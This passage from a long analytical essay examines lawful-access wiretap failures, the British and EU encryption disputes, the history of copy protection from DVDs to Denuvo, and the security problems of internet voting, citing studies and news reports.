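Nobody has run a worldwide escrow system, so both sides use telephone networks as evidence, because governments have required built-in access to them for decades. A 1994 US law requires carriers to be able to conduct wiretaps, and many countries have similar rules.

The best-known failure took place in Athens, where Vodafone Greece used a telephone switch made by the Swedish company Ericsson. As Abelson and colleagues recount, Vodafone had not bought the switch's wiretapping functions and so lacked the tools for auditing their use, but an upgrade in 2003 installed the functions anyway. Someone turned them on and for ten months in 2004 and 2005 tapped the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. The wiretapping was discovered only because some text messages went astray, and the culprits were still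 unknown in 2015. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, probably for money. The NSA later examined switches built to meet government wiretap rules and found security problems in every one submitted to it.

The American case was much larger. In 2024 US officials discovered that hackers working for the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into telecoms companies. By that December the White House had counted at least nine. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign spy agency can use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials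 and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

These cases refute any assurance that only lawful users will use a system built for lawful access. They are weaker evidence about encrypted systems, because ordinary phone calls pass through a carrier's equipment unencrypted. An intruder who controls enough of the network can listen without using the wiretap system, and public accounts of Salt Typhoon do not establish that the hackers used wiretap equipment to hear calls. Better auditing might have exposed the Athens operation within days. A defender of escrow can fairly argue that a small organisation could protect a single store of keys better than a carrier protects thousands of poorly maintained machines.

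Wiretap access to telephone networks, though, is easier to secure than universal access to encrypted data would be. Carriers buy similar equipment from a few manufacturers and mostly answer to one government, whereas apps come from a huge number of developers and cross borders. A failure would also do more harm with encrypted data, because a stolen escrow key would expose messages that no outsider could otherwise have read, while a broken wiretap system exposes calls that the carrier could have heard anyway. The cases don't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other wiretap systems have been misused without anyone noticing.

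### Britain's orders to Apple

In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to maintain the ability to help investigators. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order covered users anywhere in the world and required Apple to remove encryption where this was "reasonably practicable". It also covered data encrypted with Advanced Data Protection, for which Apple does not have the keys.

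After The Washington Post revealed the order in February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to switch it off. Computer Weekly describes this as a refusal to comply, while Martin thinks Apple "effectively complied". Both are partly right. Apple says it has never built a master key, and it did not add one to Advanced Data Protection. But new users in Britain now get only standard iCloud protection, under which Apple keeps the keys to backups and photographs and can decrypt them in response to a warrant. In November 2026 existing users still had no deadline for switching the feature off, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

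Standard iCloud already allows access to users' data through keys that Apple holds, and no theft of those keys has come to light. This is some evidence that one rich company can protect such keys, although a theft might go unnoticed. Microsoft, also a rich company, had an important signing key stolen, and in 2023 hackers linked to China used it to read email at the US State Department and other organisations.

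Because the British order applied worldwide, it caused the kind of jurisdictional conflict that the 2015 experts had predicted. Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, said the order could undermine Americans' privacy, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about with China. In October 2025, according to the timeline in Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Financial Times reported that Britain had withdrawn the order and issued a second one aimed at British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, then dismissed Apple's first legal challenge. By August 2026 Apple had filed another.

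The government had argued that even confirming that a notice existed would damage national security. The tribunal rejected this on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that Apple had received one, but agreed that its contents should stay secret. It has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson compared the power to a judge's authority to allow a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and said that such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a reasonable political argument, but outside experts cannot review the security of an arrangement whose terms are secret.

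### The European Union's two plans

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online that would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". In 2023 the European Parliament took the position that scanning orders should require a judge's approval, have a time limit and be used only as a last resort. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the obligation to scan all private messages (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*), but it wanted companies to be free to scan voluntarily.

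They can already do so under temporary rules. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that these rules exempt end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal. The dispute over the permanent rules is mainly about who may be scanned. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) explains that the choice is between letting companies scan all their users and requiring them to scan suspects. Parliament still insists on targeted searches with a judge's permission, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

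By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent rules too, which France later described as a concession by the member states. But the exclusion is no longer secure. In early December the German Bar Association warned that Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, had proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The association believes this could allow companies to use client-side scanning, although it would not require them to.

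Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Patrick Breyer, a campaigner and former member of the European Parliament (Breyer 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). On the other side, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the parties agreed "without delay" (O'Keeffe 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

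The Commission has a separate plan for police access to data in general. In June 2025 it promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, to identify ways to give police lawful access while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. It also wants Europol, the EU's police agency, to have better tools for breaking encryption from 2030. The plan does not yet specify a design for lawful access, so the 2015 experts' questions still apply to it.

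### What police do instead

Police can often get around encryption by hacking a user's device. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it open the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI dropped the case when an outside company found a way in. Many police forces now buy tools that exploit flaws in phones.

The largest known operation of this kind targeted EncroChat, a company that sold modified phones with encrypted messaging to about 60,000 customers, many of them criminals. French police traced its servers to northern France. In 2020, working with Dutch police, they used the servers to send the phones malicious software that copied messages before encryption or after decryption. By June 2023, Europol had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide and nearly €900 million in assets seized or frozen. The FBI secretly controlled another phone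 company, Anom, from the start. Every message sent on an Anom phone also went to the police, much as in the GCHQ proposal, but only Anom's phones, which were marketed to criminals, were affected.

Hacking confines the danger mostly to the people under investigation, but it creates other problems. A government that wants to exploit a flaw has a reason not to tell the manufacturer, which leaves everyone else exposed. Abelson and colleagues also noted that agencies would prefer antivirus companies not to detect their malware. EncroChat defendants in several countries have challenged evidence obtained by a method that France kept secret.

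Officials say that hacking is too slow, expensive and unreliable to replace court orders, which any police force can send to a company. Manufacturers fix the flaws that hacking relies on, small police forces can't afford the best tools, and ordinary suspects use the same phones and apps as everyone else. Hacking also requires a suspect, so it can't find an abuser whom nobody has reported, which is why child-protection groups want scanning.

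It is harder to establish how often encryption defeats an investigation. For months the FBI supported its case by saying it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year. In 2018 it admitted it had counted many phones more than once, and The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

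## Copy protection for music, films and games

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that lets a customer play or use a work but not copy it freely. For example, an online shop sends a customer an encrypted film, and an approved player obtains the key and decrypts it. Stamp, in *Digital Rights Management*, describes DRM as an attempt to keep "remote control" over digital content. Without it, he writes, a novelist selling a book online might make only one sale, because the first buyer could send perfect copies to a large part of the world.

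Some of the experts who opposed key escrow also studied copy protection. In *What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM*, Godwin thanks an informal group of experts on DRM's risks. The group included Hal Abelson, Steve Bellovin, Matt Blaze and Bruce Schneier, who had all signed the 1997 report on key escrow. That report warned that outsiders might steal the keys, whereas the people most likely to look for a DRM key are the paying customers.

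### The argument against DRM

The argument has three steps:

1. The customer is also the attacker. Ordinary encryption protects a message from outsiders and lets the recipient do anything with it. DRM has to show a film to a customer and also stop that customer from copying it.
2. The customer's device must hold both the locked work and the key, because otherwise it couldn't play the work. The customer owns the device and can examine it in private for as long as it takes.
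3. One unlocked copy is enough. The person who unlocks a film can share it with everyone, including people who could never have unlocked it themselves.

Schneier (2001) argued in "The Futility of Digital Copy Prevention" that digital files cannot be made uncopyable "any more than water can be made not ...". He divided the public into average users, hackers and professional pirates, and agreed that almost any protection will stop average users. A safe that defeats 99.9% of burglars is a good safe, because the other 0.1% will rarely try to open it. Copy protection that defeats 99.9% of hackers still fails, because a hacker who breaks it can put the method into a program that anyone can download.

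Schneier applied this verdict to products without examining them closely. According to *Copy This! Can 'Military' Technology Beat Digital Piracy?*, a journalist sent him a detailed description of a new system called InTether, and he replied with a one-sentence prediction that it would fail and a copy of his essay.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, examines what happens after someone unlocks a work. It uses "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. It assumes that some users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy works that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link those people. It follows from these assumptions that any popular work will leak and that copies will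 then spread to whoever wants them.

Biddle and colleagues also called a system weak if it was "break once, break everywhere", meaning that breaking one player helps to break the others. This is another name for a class break. Even a system without this weakness can fail, because a person who has broken only one player can share the films it unlocks.

Their conclusion about DRM depended on how well people could share files. If copies reached everyone instantly, even sophisticated DRM would be useless. If people could share only within small, isolated groups, even weak DRM would be "highly effective", because somebody in each group would have to break it. The engineers thought most real cases lay between these extremes. They also thought lawsuits could shut down services with a central index, as had happened to Napster, the first popular music-sharing service.

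Schneier made the stronger claim that copy prevention is "abstractly" impossible. He was right if the goal is to prevent all copying of a film, since anyone who can watch it can point a camera at the screen. But he also wrote that copying is a lot harder on a dedicated device, such as a games console, on which customers cannot run their own programs. That may be enough for sellers, so DRM may be worth using even if copying is always possible.

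In *Copy protection technology is doomed*, Wallach (2001) argued that a copyright holder's best protection was a reasonably priced service that people preferred to free file sharing, and thought flat-rate subscriptions were a promising start. Biddle and colleagues expected sellers to earn more from unprotected files than from protected ones, because buyers pay for a protected song but can do less with it than with a pirated copy.

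### DVDs and the law against circumvention

Film studios protected DVDs with an encryption system called CSS, and the companies that made players had to keep its keys secret. In October 1999 a group of programmers, including a 15-year-old Norwegian named Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. The group had found a key in a software player whose maker had not hidden it properly. The keys were also only 40 bits long, so a home computer could try every possible one.

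The studios could not repair CSS because millions of existing players had to keep playing new discs, so they turned to the law. A 1996 treaty required its members to outlaw bypassing copy protection, and the United States did so in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The European Union adopted similar rules in 2001. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the American law forbids people to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works or to hand out tools or instructions for doing it. A person can break this law without infringing any copyright. The US government reviews a list of exemptions every three years, but most of them only let people bypass a lock and do not let anyone sell them a tool for it.

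In 2000 a New York court ordered a hacker magazine to remove DeCSS from its website. But a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003, partly because he was entitled to watch films he had bought. By then people had copied DeCSS all over the world, and some had printed the code on T-shirts. Schneier had predicted this too, pointing out that an American law did not bind other countries.

The law did work against companies. In 2004, American court orders stopped 321 Studios from selling its popular DVD-copying software, and the company soon closed. Copying tools survived, but people could not buy a DVD player that copied their films to a hard disk.

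CSS therefore failed as security, but its failure did not ruin the DVD business. Biddle and colleagues wrote that protected DVDs had "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", and sales kept growing for several years after DeCSS appeared. In 1999 few people had the bandwidth or disk space to share films. DVDs were also cheap and convenient enough that most people had little reason to copy them.

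### The SDMI challenge

Music companies had sold CDs without encryption since the 1980s, so they could not add copy protection to the music people already owned. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of about 200 music and technology companies, planned instead to put a watermark in new recordings. A watermark is a hidden signal that listeners should not hear and that nobody should be able to remove without spoiling the sound. Approved players would check for the watermark and block illicit copies.

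In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to try to remove four watermarks and defeat two other technologies, with prizes of up to $10,000. It allowed about three weeks and did not explain how the watermarks worked. A team from Princeton, Rice University and the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, led by Edward Felten and including Wallach, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. SDMI disputed the result. The team gave up the prize money because accepting it would have required the team to keep its methods secret.

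Felten's team planned to present its research at a conference in April 2001. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, warned in a letter that publication could expose the researchers to legal action under the DMCA. The researchers withdrew the paper, but a copy had already leaked, and Schneier reported that the site hosting it counted more than 50,000 visits to the paper within a day. The RIAA then said it had never intended to sue. The team asked a court to confirm its right to publish and presented the paper that August. In November the judge dismissed the case because the RIAA was no longer threatening anyone.

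Legal pressure delayed the paper by about four months. By the time the team presented it, SDMI had failed to agree on a technology and had suspended its work. The episode also showed how a law against circumvention can distort the evidence about security. If researchers face lawsuits for reporting that a protection system is weak, customers and record companies may keep trusting it, while pirates who publish anonymously have less to fear.

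Biddle and colleagues thought that watermark detection would fail even if a law required it. Customers will prefer players that don't check for watermarks, because those players are more useful to them. Every detector must also contain the information needed to find the mark, which helps anyone trying to remove it. The film industry later tried a watermark called Cinavia, which new Blu-ray players have had to detect since 2012. It can stop an illicit copy from playing on those players, but not on a computer or phone that doesn't check for it.

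### Blu-ray's revocable keys

The designers of Blu-ray, which went on sale in 2006, tried to correct the main weakness of CSS. Their system, AACS, gave each player its own set of keys. If a player's keys leaked, the licensing body could design future discs so that those keys would not open them, while other players would still work. Hackers could still copy discs already on sale, but they would need a new key for later ones.

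Within about a year of the launch, hackers had extracted keys from software players. The licensing body revoked those keys in spring 2007 and made owners of the affected software install an update. Hackers found a key that opened the next generation of discs before any of them went on sale. Both sides have repeated the process many times since.

Revocation made piracy more work than it had been with DVDs, because copying programs needed regular updates. It did not keep films off file-sharing networks, since revoking a key has no effect on copies that somebody has already unlocked. It also works better for software players, which owners can update, than for standalone players. A studio that revoked the keys of a popular standalone player would prevent honest customers from watching new films.

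### What mathematicians proved about hiding secrets in programs

A software player must use its key without revealing it. Programmers try to do this with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it works as before but is very hard to understand. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can perfectly obfuscate every program.

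By "perfectly" they meant that a person who has the rewritten code learns nothing useful beyond what the person could learn by feeding the program inputs and reading its outputs. To show that no method always achieves this, they designed programs that no method can protect. A simplified example contains two long random numbers, *a* and *b*, and a secret message. It follows two rules:

- If the input is *a*, it outputs *b*.
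- If the input is another program, it runs that program on *a*. If the result is *b*, it outputs the secret.

People who can only try inputs have practically no chance of learning the secret, because they would have to guess *a* or write a program that turns *a* into *b*. But people who have the code can give the program a copy of itself as input. Because the copy turns *a* into *b*, the program outputs the secret. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the obfuscated program must behave like the original. The full proof needs further steps to cover programs that accept only inputs shorter than their own code.

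Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Researchers proposed ways to do this from 2013, but many relied on new assumptions that others soon refuted. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve the goal if a few well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

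Neither result shows whether commercial DRM can work. Barak and colleagues proved that no method can perfectly hide how some specially designed programs work. A video player may not be one of those programs, and a company that only wants to slow pirates down doesn't need to hide its code perfectly.

Jain, Lin and Sahai's result doesn't make DRM secure either. Their method was far too slow for a video player, and indistinguishability does not by itself guarantee that a key stays hidden. The argument against DRM never depended on the theorem, because even with perfect obfuscation, the player has to output the film, and the customer can record it. The customer can also copy the entire player, with the key inside, without understanding how it works.

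### Music downloads dropped DRM

Apple opened its online music store in 2003 and sold songs with DRM because the record companies insisted on it. In February 2007 its chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter urging them to drop the requirement. He pointed out that in 2006 the companies had sold under 2 billion songs online with DRM and over 20 billion on CDs without it. Putting DRM on the online copy achieved little if anyone could make an unprotected copy from the CD.

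EMI, one of the four largest record companies, began selling unprotected songs through Apple that spring. Amazon opened a DRM-free music shop in September and was selling songs from all four companies by early 2008. In January 2009 Apple announced that it would drop DRM from all its songs by the end of March.

The record companies also had a business reason to drop DRM. Songs with Apple's DRM played only on Apple's devices, so customers who had bought many such songs were reluctant to switch brands. This gave Apple power over prices. The songs Amazon sold without DRM also played on iPods.

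The companies made the change at different times, which allowed the economist Laurina Zhang to compare albums with and without DRM. In a 2018 paper, she found that removing DRM raised digital sales by about 10%, with the largest gains for less popular albums and no measurable gain for bestsellers. This supports the prediction that unprotected files would earn more, at least for music that was already easy to copy.

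Subscription services such as Spotify then replaced most downloads and brought DRM back, because a subscriber pays for access and is not supposed to keep the songs after cancelling. In December 2025 the pirate library Anna's Archive said it had copied about 86 million songs from Spotify, and Spotify confirmed that someone had bypassed its DRM to access some of its audio files. Subscribers still pay for a convenient catalogue, as Wallach had hoped, even though free copies exist.

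### Hardware protection for streaming video

Video services kept DRM and moved much of it into hardware. The main systems are Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay. In their strongest form they work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into a protected part of each device's processor.
2. The service sends the film in encrypted form. The device uses its secret key to prove what it is and requests permission to play the film.
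3. The service checks that nobody has reported the device as compromised. It then sends the film's key, encrypted so that only that device can read it.
4. The protected part of the processor decrypts the film. The rest of the device, including any program the customer installs, never handles the unlocked picture.
5. The device encrypts the picture again before sending it along a cable to a television.

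In 2001 Schneier had described the same plan, to move decryption out of the ordinary computer and into the screen and speakers. He expected this to make breaking DRM harder but not impossible. Video services now usually send their highest resolution only to devices with hardware protection and a lower one to others.

Hardware protection weakens the second step of the argument, because a customer can own a key without being able to read it. But manufacturers sell thousands of models, and pirates need only one that leaks its keys. In 2010 someone published the master key for HDCP, the system that encrypts the picture on its way to the screen. Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that the key was genuine. Software-only protection is weaker still. In 2024 the Polish researcher Adam Gowdiak reported that he could obtain the keys to films from several large services on Windows computers.

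A service can block a compromised device, which limits how many films pirates can unlock with it, but the films they have already unlocked stay unlocked. In 2026 the major services still rely on these systems, and pirates still commonly offer copies of new programmes soon after release. Hardware has had more success in preventing ordinary subscribers from saving films.

### Delaying piracy instead of preventing it

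Since a game earns much of its money soon after release, a publisher can benefit from protection that lasts only a few weeks. This is an easier goal than the one Schneier attacked. Protection can meet it even if someone eventually breaks it, so predicting an eventual break is not enough to show that the product will fail.

Games are easier to protect than films in some ways. Biddle and colleagues thought it more practical to tie a program to one computer than to protect a song or film, because a program needs only to resist tampering, while a song also needs a hidden key. But they also observed that crackers had defeated every software copy protection released up to 2002. An online game can avoid the problem by keeping an essential part of itself on the company's servers, so that the customer's computer never holds the whole work.

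The best-known product for delaying piracy is Denuvo, which an Austrian company of the same name has sold since 2014. It makes games hard to crack, which means altering them to run without checking for a valid purchase. Some early games protected by Denuvo went uncracked for months. But *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (Schneier, 2017) noted that by October 2017 crackers needed less than a day for some new ones. One of Schneier's readers commented that a single day's protection was "commercially useless".

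In a paper for the journal *Entertainment Computing*, William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what the delay is worth. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he studied 86 games with Denuvo that were released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that he used user reviews and player counts in place of sales figures, which Steam does not publish.

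Volckmann compared games that all had Denuvo but lost its protection at different times. Comparing protected games with unprotected ones could mislead, because publishers may choose Denuvo for the games they expect to sell best. TweakTown quotes him as saying he used "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If luck largely determines when a crack appears, the revenue of games still protected in a given week shows what the cracked games would have earned had they stayed protected.

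A game cracked in its first week lost about 20% of its total revenue, and one cracked after six weeks lost about 5%. TechSpot reports that the loss was close to zero if the protection lasted twelve weeks. According to heise online's *Games*, Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove Denuvo "with minimal losses" and might win over customers who dislike it.

These figures depend on the assumption that crackers' choice of targets is unrelated to sales. If crackers rushed to crack games whose sales were about to fall anyway, the estimate would overstate the loss from piracy. Notebookcheck reports that Volckmann found nothing that reliably predicted how long protection would last, which makes such a pattern less likely. Reviews and player counts are also imperfect measures of revenue, because a discount can bring in many players but little money.

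Volckmann's study does not establish that Denuvo pays for itself. Publishers pay for it, and some players avoid games that use it. Since every game in the sample had Denuvo, Volckmann could not measure how many sales it drove away. According to the Rotterdam School of Management's *Studie*, a study from the school suggested that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it. Piracy also doesn't always reduce sales. In a paper about films, *Latent Estimation of Piracy Quality and its Effect on Revenues and Distribution*, Koschmann and Qian (2020) note that earlier researchers had found illegal copies both replacing sales and encouraging them.

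Even so, Volckmann's results count against the prediction in the darknet paper that stronger protection would tend to lose money. Removing DRM seems to have helped music sales, but protection that lasts even a few weeks seems to be worth a good deal for a new game.

### Denuvo in 2026

Denuvo's copy protection for games often lasted less than a day in 2026. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that pirates created a new kind of bypass late in 2025. It leaves Denuvo's checks in the game and answers them from a deeper level of the computer. Pirates could use one bypass for many games with little extra work. TechSpot reported that they used it to bypass the protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours of release, and DSOGaming reported that they had *Pragmata* running the day before it went on sale. By spring, crackers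 said they had bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual reality headsets (PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*).

If Volckmann's estimates still apply, new games bypassed this early would lose about 20% of their revenue. But to use the bypass, people have to switch off some of their computers' security features, which exposes them to malicious software, as TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* explains. Players who will not take that risk may still buy the game, so a bypass could do less harm to sales than an ordinary crack. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, said in March that it was working on stronger versions for the affected games.

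Ordinary cracks also kept appearing. An anonymous cracker, voices38, released five in one day in September 2026. That month Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, but the DMCA lets anyone harmed by circumvention sue. Van der Sar believes this was the company's first case against a cracker in an American court, and notes that voices38 had released cracks for games beyond those 26 before Denuvo filed its list.

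The group behind the new bypasses disbanded two weeks after the lawsuit, and a member had cited concern about legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). A court let Denuvo demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, to identify voices38, the person it had sued. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, reports that Discord had almost no information left, Reddit refused to hand anything over, and Valve's records pointed to at least five countries without giving a usable name. In November Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days to identify voices38, who had released a crack for *Phantom Blade Zero* a few days earlier.

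## Internet voting: the argument against it

A game publisher can profit from copy protection that lasts only six weeks. An election leaves less room for partial success because officials must count the votes correctly without anyone being able to find out how another person voted, and they must also produce evidence good enough to persuade the losing side.

Any two of these are fairly easy to achieve without the third. A show of hands gives a correct count and excellent evidence, but no secrecy. A trusted official who collected votes in private could offer secrecy and a correct count, but the losers would have to take the official's word for the result. Paper ballots in a locked box provide all three reasonably well. Observers from every party can watch the box all day and then the count, and nobody can tell whose ballot is whose.

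### Software independence

Observers can't watch a computer count votes the way they can watch a ballot box. In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a test for voting systems that use computers. A system is software-independent if no hidden fault in its software, accidental or planted, can change the result undetectably. The software may still contain errors, but an error that changes the winner must leave evidence that people can find without trusting the software.

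A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test. If it records a vote for Jones when the voter touches Smith, every recount will repeat the mistake. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes, because people can count the same ballots by hand. Testing machines beforehand is a poor substitute. Rivest and Wack cite a machine that held only 3,000 votes when officials expected it to hold 10,000. The machine lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be rerun. They thought tests would probably have missed the error.

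Rivest and Wack also distinguish a strong form of software independence from a weak one. In the strong form, officials who discover an error can correct the result, for example by counting the paper. In the weak form, officials who discover an error can only hold the election again.

In ordinary internet voting, the only record of a vote is the one the voter's phone or computer sends. Some promoters answer that the election office can print each ballot when it arrives. Free Speech For People, an American group that campaigns against internet voting, rejects this answer in *Misleading claims from Bradley Tusk and Mobile Voting Project* (2026). Malicious software can change a vote after the voter has reviewed it and before it reaches the printer, so the paper may record the attacker's choice.

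### The Pentagon's SERVE project

The US Department of Defense runs a small office that helps military personnel and other Americans abroad to vote. In 2000 the office let 84 of them vote over the internet. Its next project, the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE), was to handle up to 100,000 real votes in 2004, from 50 counties in seven states. According to the Department of Defense's *Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment*, people could have voted from nearly any Windows computer. A central server would have held the encrypted ballots until local officials downloaded them to a dedicated laptop to decrypt and count.

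The office asked ten outside experts, deliberately including known critics, to review the design's security. In January 2004 four of the ten published their own report, *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004). They warned that a virus on voters' computers could change votes, that attackers could flood the server so that nobody could vote, and that buyers could purchase votes automatically. One person anywhere in the world might do these things on a large scale, in some cases undetected.

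Jefferson and colleagues were impressed by the engineers' skill and thought no other team could do better, because the office had taken on "an essentially impossible task". The weaknesses lay in home computers and the internet itself, and every variation on SERVE that they examined had the same weaknesses. They saw no good way to build such a system without a radical redesign of home computers and the internet or "some unforeseen security breakthrough". Jefferson told a reporter that the redesign would take "on the order of a decade, at best".

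The four critics also argued before the trial that a trouble-free run would prove little, because a clever attack might leave no trace and attackers would have more time and a stronger incentive at later elections. Both points are sound, but they mean that no result of the trial could have counted in SERVE's favour, which is the difficulty Herley described.

Other members of the panel disagreed with the four critics. Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University complained that the probabilities in the critics' table of attacks were made up. "It was all just guessing," he said in Government Executive's *Voted Down* (2004). He thought the risks deserved serious consideration but were not necessarily likely. Route Fifty's *Some security analysts cast a 'no' vote* (2004) reports that another member, Thad Hall, asked why Americans should not vote online if the government encouraged them to file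 their taxes online. The comparison with taxes ignores ballot secrecy, but Shamos had a point about the probabilities. Jefferson and colleagues admitted that nobody could estimate the chance of a successful attack, so their advice to cancel SERVE depended on how bad an attack would be, not on evidence that one was likely.

Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, cancelled SERVE's use in the 2004 election on 30 January, ten days after the date of the report. A Pentagon spokeswoman blamed "our inability to ensure the legitimacy of the votes" (Garamone 2004, *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans*). The project's own account instead cites concern that the public criticism could undermine confidence in the system. The department also stopped the independent tests before they finished, so nobody found out how well SERVE would have resisted an attack.

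### The Washington, DC trial

In 2010 the election board in Washington, DC, built a simpler system for its overseas voters and invited the public to attack it in a mock election. Voters would download a PDF ballot, mark it and upload it to a server, which would encrypt it. A University of Michigan team attacked the system and described the result in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012).

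To encrypt a ballot, the server inserted the uploaded file's name into a command. The programmers had enclosed the name in double quotation marks, but the server would still run any commands hidden inside it, so the team uploaded "ballots" whose names contained commands. Within 48 hours of the system's launch, they had almost complete control of the server. They replaced every ballot with one of their own and set the server to replace later ones too. They could also see how nearly everyone had voted, because the server had kept unencrypted copies of the ballots. They found a 937-page file of letters containing the passwords that voters were about to use in the real election. Separately, starting with a default password printed in a device's manual, they took over network equipment and locked out its administrators.

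The team also made the final "Thank You" page play the University of Michigan's fight song. Officials still took about 36 hours to respond, and learned of the attack only because someone on a mailing list asked what the tune was. The city then dropped its plan to accept ballots online that November.

The programmers could have closed this hole by using single quotation marks. The trial therefore exposed a flaw in one product, and a supporter of internet voting could say it worked as intended by finding the flaw in time. But Wolchok and colleagues argued that ordinary web software offers many places for mistakes this small, and that an attacker needs only one. A test that found no flaws would also have been weak evidence that the system was secure, because the server's logs recorded only a handful of simple attempted attacks by anyone else. If the Michigan team had not taken part, the city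 might have gone ahead.

### The 2018 report and the Voatz app

In 2018 the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, found that no known technology could secure ballots returned online. They also recommended human-readable paper ballots for every American election by 2020 (press release, *New Report Identifies Steps to Secure Americans’ Votes*, 2018).

Companies had begun to offer blockchains as a solution. A blockchain is a shared record, kept on many computers, that is very hard to alter later. It can protect votes after they are recorded, including false ones. The National Academies warned that blockchains would give attackers additional targets.

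The best-known product of this kind was Voatz, a phone app that West Virginia let some overseas voters use in 2018. In early 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined part of its code. They easily bypassed its malware protection, found that whoever controlled the company's server could change votes, and showed that an eavesdropper could work out whom a voter had chosen. Voatz disputed the findings. In *Valentine’s Day Myth-Busters* (2020) it invited critics to test its latest versions through a public reward programme, which it said nearly 100 researchers had joined.

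Voatz had also hired a security company, Trail of Bits, to examine the system. Trail of Bits confirmed the MIT findings and listed 79 problems, about a third of them severe. Its *Voatz Threat Assessment* (2020) called the system "highly convoluted, manual, and under-documented". Confirmation from a company Voatz was paying is stronger evidence than either side's public statements.

In April 2020, when the pandemic had revived interest in voting from home, more than 40 scientists and campaigners cited these results in the R Street Institute's *Letter to Governors and Secretaries of State*. They wrote that secure internet voting was impossible "now or in the immediate future". The signers included Blaze, Bellovin and Schneier, who had signed the 1997 report on key escrow, and Felten and Wallach, from the team that attacked the music industry's watermarks. The verdicts on escrow, copy protection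 and voting are therefore not fully independent, because many of the same people reached them.

### How voters could check their own ballots

SERVE, the Washington system and Voatz all asked voters to trust software. End-to-end verifiable voting systems are meant to remove that need by letting voters check that the system recorded their vote and letting anyone check that it counted the recorded votes. They typically work like this:

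1. The voter's app encrypts the ballot, sends it to the election office and gives the voter a tracking code.
2. The office publishes all the encrypted ballots. Voters use their codes to find their own in the list.
3. Several trustees shuffle the ballots to break the link between ballots and voters. They publish a mathematical proof that they did not add, remove or change any.
4. The trustees decrypt the shuffled ballots together, since none of them holds the whole key. Anyone can check their proof and count the votes.

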